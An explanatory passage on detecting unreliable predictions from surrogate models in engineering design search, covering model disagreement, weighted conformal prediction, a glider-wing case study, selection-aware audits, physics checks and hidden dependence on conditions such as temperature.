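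### Disagreement between models

Another way to detect unreliable predictions is to fit several models and check whether they agree. Suppose each prediction equals the true value plus an error c that all the models share, plus an individual error with standard deviation s. The spread of the predictions then estimates s but not c, however many models are fitted. Disagreement therefore shows that some models are wrong, but models may agree because they share the same error, as the straight lines fitted to different samples of the aerofoil readings did.

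Using different kinds of model makes shared errors less likely. When an engineer fits both a straight line and a parabola to all twenty aerofoil readings, the line predicts a lift of 3.3 at 40 degrees and the parabola predicts −0.45. Both predictions are wrong, but they differ so much that the engineer would know not to trust either. Five neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights give much less protection, because they share the same data and form.

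### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin with a known success rate. The engineer keeps, for example, 99 measured designs out of the training data and records the model's error on each. If a new design comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. The new error therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error, so the engineer uses that recorded error as the margin on either side of the prediction. This works for any model, although a bad model gets a wide margin.

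The reasoning fails when a search picks the new design. For the aerofoil, held-back readings between 0 and 10 degrees would give a margin of a few hundredths, and the true lift at 40 degrees would be far outside it. Ma and Zhao measured the same effect by using 120 held-back candidates to set a lower bound that the true value should fall below at most 20% of the time. For random candidates, the true value fell below the bound 12% to 23% of the time. When the model chose the best of 100 candidates, the rate varied from 0% to 99% across 16 combinations of task, model and training data.

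*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) corrects for the difference between the designs in the data and those the search proposes. It gives more weight to errors on the kinds of design that the search favours. Each error's weight is the probability that the search proposes that design, divided by the probability that the design would appear in the data.

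Suppose 10 of 100 held-back designs are unusual, but the search proposes unusual designs 90% of the time. Each unusual design has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each familiar one 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so the held-back designs have a total weight of 100. The new design, if unusual, adds another 9, because its error might be larger than any recorded. For a 90% margin, the recorded errors within the margin must make up 90% of the total weight of 109. This is just possible if the margin is as large as the worst recorded error. If only 5 of the 100 held-back designs were unusual, the new design would have a weight of 18 out of 118, or 15%. The recorded errors could never reach 90%, so the margin would be infinite, meaning that the data cannot support a 90% claim about that design.

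The calculation is harder when there are too few data to hold any back, because each measurement affects the model and therefore what the search produces. Fannjiang and colleagues handle this by refitting the model with each data point left out in turn and working out what the search would then have produced.

They tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness other researchers had already measured. They trained models on 96 to 384 variants and drew designs at random, with a setting that controlled how strongly the draw favoured high predictions. Over 2,000 repeats at each setting, the margins contained the true brightness about 90% of the time, and never more than 92.4%. But when there was little training data and the draw strongly favoured high predictions, many margins spanned the whole range of brightness and so gave no useful information.

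A second test used more than eight million variants of a virus shell, and again about 90% of the margins were correct. Under the strongest search, more than 17% of designs got an infinite margin, while almost none did under the weaker searches. An engineer can use such results to decide how hard to search before making any proteins.

The method requires the engineer to know, or estimate by rerunning the search, how likely the search is to propose each design. The data must also have had some chance of including every design the search might propose. The method corrects for a search that favours rare designs, but it offers no guarantee at 40 degrees, which the aerofoil data had no chance of including. The guarantee also applies to one random proposal. It does not hold if the engineer draws a thousand and builds only the highest scorer, because that choice changes the probabilities again.

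### A glider wing with all three warnings

In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) combined distance, disagreement and conformal prediction. They ran 150,000 simulations in Tornado, a program that calculates the forces on a wing by treating it as a grid of small vortices. They then trained five neural networks to predict properties such as lift, drag and the loads where the wing joins the body.

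They set two limits using 15,000 simulations that the networks had not trained on. One limit was on a wing's average distance to the 20 nearest training points. They rejected any wing for which this distance was greater than in 95% of those simulations.

The other limit came from conformal prediction. A useful wing has to meet several requirements at once, so 14 predicted properties all had to fall within their margins. If each margin held 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 14 would hold only 49% of the time. Lipaei and colleagues therefore divided each error by the networks' disagreement plus a small constant, and recorded the largest of the 14 ratios for each held-back case. This ratio was below 3.34 in 95% of cases, so they set every margin at 3.34 times the sum of the disagreement and the constant. During the search, each wing was evaluated at the pessimistic end of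 its margins.

Of 16,384 candidate wings, 13,418 passed the distance limit at all three flight speeds and 2,998 met every requirement. Before running any new simulations, the researchers chose 20 wings with different compromises between drag, bending load and stability. They then simulated each wing at the three speeds, for a total of 60 new runs.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| All 14 properties within the conformal margins | 58 of 60 runs |
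| All 14 properties within the networks' own 95% margins | 10 of 60 runs |
| All design requirements met | 60 of 60 runs |
| Largest error in lift | 2.4% of the required weight (limit 5%) |

The two misses were small errors in drag at the lowest speed. The networks' own margins did poorly, which shows how misleading raw disagreement can be even when the predictions are accurate. In a separate test, the correlation between disagreement and actual error was only 0.07 to 0.30.

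Lipaei and colleagues also tested the conformal margins on 12,000 extreme cases, including unusually slender wings. All 14 properties stayed within the margins in only 74% of these cases. Widening the margins for cases further from the data raised this to 91%. Distance from the data was therefore a useful warning, but the team did not repeat the search without the distance limit, so we can't tell how many bad wings the limit excluded.

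The test was also fairly easy, because the search sampled wings evenly from the same ranges as the training data, and most of them passed the distance limit. The new runs used Tornado again, so they show that the networks reproduced Tornado's results but don't test whether those results were right. Tornado ignores the air's viscosity and can't model a stalled wing. If one of the 20 wings would stall in real air, all of its simulations could still have agreed with the predictions.

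### Auditing the designs that a model selects

Ma and Zhao instead propose running true evaluations on the designs that the model selects. They had already proved that a model can be accurate on average and still select bad designs, and they show that testing random candidates can miss this problem.

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses from pools of 100 candidates, and the engineer will accept a seriously overrated choice at most 1% of the time. In the worst case, a single overrated candidate in the pool always wins, so only about one candidate in 10,000 may be overrated. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes tests of about 30,000 random candidates without finding an overrated one, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 5%.

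A selection-aware audit imitates the search. The engineer draws a pool of 100 candidates, uses the model to choose one, measures only that one, and repeats this with new pools. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. If a failure rate of 10% is acceptable, 29 tests are enough. Three hundred true evaluations are practical for software but probably too expensive for robots or aircraft.

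Ma and Zhao tested both kinds of audit on three tasks for which they knew every candidate's true value. In two tasks, the model chose settings for a machine-learning program, and in the third it chose among 15,625 neural-network designs. In one task, two linear models built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, but when choosing from pools of 1,000, the first never picked an overrated candidate and the second always did. A random audit can also be too strict. It would have rejected another model that overrated 4.8% of random candidates but none of those it selected.

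They then fitted 432 models of six kinds, varying the amount of training data and whether it came from all the candidates or only the worse half. For each model, they measured the average value lost when it chose from 100 candidates. They compared this loss with R² and with an audit that counts how often a newly drawn candidate is clearly better than the model's choice. The table gives the strength of each measure's rank correlation with the loss, where 1 means the measure put the models in exactly the right order.

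| Task and training data | Audit, thousands of rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, all candidates | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| First program, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Second program, all candidates | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Second program, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Neural networks, all candidates | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Neural networks, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

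The first column makes the audit look better than it should, because an audit with thousands of rounds nearly measures the loss itself, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The 120-round column is a fairer comparison, and the audit was still better than R² in all six rows. But each round takes two true evaluations, so even this version requires 240 per model, whereas R² needs only a set of measured candidates. R² was reasonably informative for the two programs and poor for the neural networks, and it was impossible to tell from its value which case applied.

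The number of true evaluations an audit needs also depends on what the engineer wants to guarantee. To set a minimum value for future choices, Ma and Zhao measured 120 chosen candidates and used the 12th lowest result. In theory, with 95% confidence in the audit, later choices should fall below this minimum at most 20% of the time. On the neural-network task, they fell below it 3% to 10% of the time. Guaranteeing that the choice is close to the best in the pool takes many more evaluations, at least 5,990 for pools of 100 and a 10% failure rate. Ma and Zhao proved that no other kind of audit could guarantee this with far fewer evaluations in the worst case, because an excellent candidate that the model underrates might be anywhere.

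An audit can save more evaluations than it uses when the engineer needs many good designs. On the neural-network task, choosing designs with a model took one-fourteenth as many true evaluations as random testing to find 100 designs in the top 1%, counting the 320 evaluations used to train and audit the model. A well-designed search without a model would also beat random testing, so the real saving is probably smaller.

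The result applies only to the audited model, and only while new candidates come from the same source. If the engineer retrains the model, the audit has to be repeated. An evolutionary search is harder to audit because each generation depends on earlier scores. The engineer would have to repeat the whole search for every test and build each winning design.

### Checks from physics and from experts

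One check that needs no statistics is whether a result obeys the conservation of energy. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 70 metres per second has 49 million joules of kinetic energy. To stop it within 335 metres, the brakes must apply an average force of at least 146 kilonewtons, ignoring drag and other losses. Feldt's simulator reported no force for some successful landings, so this calculation would have exposed the fault. The check misses many other errors, such as the aerofoil's predicted lift of 4.41, which is wrong but does not violate the conservation of energy.

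An engineer can also rerun the winning design with a finer time step. In the example of the weight on a spring, the Euler method multiplied the energy about 50-fold in a second. Steps half as long would multiply it about 7-fold, and steps a tenth as long about 1.5-fold. If a design's score changes this much, the score probably depends on numerical error. This check adds little computing time because only the winner needs the slower simulation. It can give false alarms for walking robots, because a tiny disturbance may change where even a sound design ends up. For these robots, it is better to compare averages over several starting positions. The check also misses errors that don't depend on the time step, such as too much friction in the simulation.

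A second simulator can catch some of those errors if its developers made different assumptions. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025), a review of machine-designed drugs, describes searches that add long, flexible chains to a molecule. The chains inflate the docking score, a quick estimate of binding, by touching more of the target protein, but they make the molecule less practical as a drug. The review recommends checking results with independent methods, such as simulations of how the atoms move. RoseTTAFold2 was a useful check on AlphaFold2's designs for the same reason.

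Expert inspection is the best way to find missing constraints. A lens designer would notice a 23-metre lens system, and a video was enough to expose the flying robot in Tsukuba. Once an expert has named a problem, a program can check for it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends rules for valid molecules, limits on their properties and filters for undesirable fragments. But experts can reject good designs that look strange, and they are unlikely to notice a robot that walks 10% too fast.

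### Why hidden dependence escapes most checks

| Method | Evaluator error | Missing constraint | Hidden dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the data | Often | If the design is unlike past ones | Only for recorded conditions |
| Disagreement between models | If the models do not share the error | No | No |
| Conformal prediction | Within the range of the data | No | No |
| Selection-aware audit | Yes, with enough tests | If the tester notices | If the tests vary the condition |
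| Conservation laws and finer time steps | Some simulator errors | No | No |
| Second simulator | If the simulators do not share the error | No | Sometimes |
| Inspection by an expert | If the result looks wrong | Often | Rarely |

Hidden dependence is difficult to detect because the score is correct when the engineer checks it. If performance depends on the design x and on a condition z, such as temperature, but every measurement was taken at the same z, the data contain no information about what happens when z changes. A model fitted to these data can be perfectly accurate, and its margins correct, for every test at that z. Even a selection-aware audit would pass Thompson's circuit if all the tests took place at 31 °C.

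Recording the conditions during a search helps detect when a design is used outside them. If Thompson's records had included the chip's temperature, which stayed between about 26 and 36 °C during the search, a distance check would have flagged its use at 43 °C as extrapolation, even if nobody knew that the circuit depended on temperature. A second simulator can help too, because a circuit that works on a chip but not in a simulation, like Thompson's original, may rely on something the simulation leaves out.

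Neither method finds every condition a design depends on. An engineer might record temperature and supply voltage, but probably wouldn't think to record whether someone had plugged in a soldering iron on the next bench. Testing a design in several laboratories, with different equipment and people, varies many such conditions without anyone having to list them.
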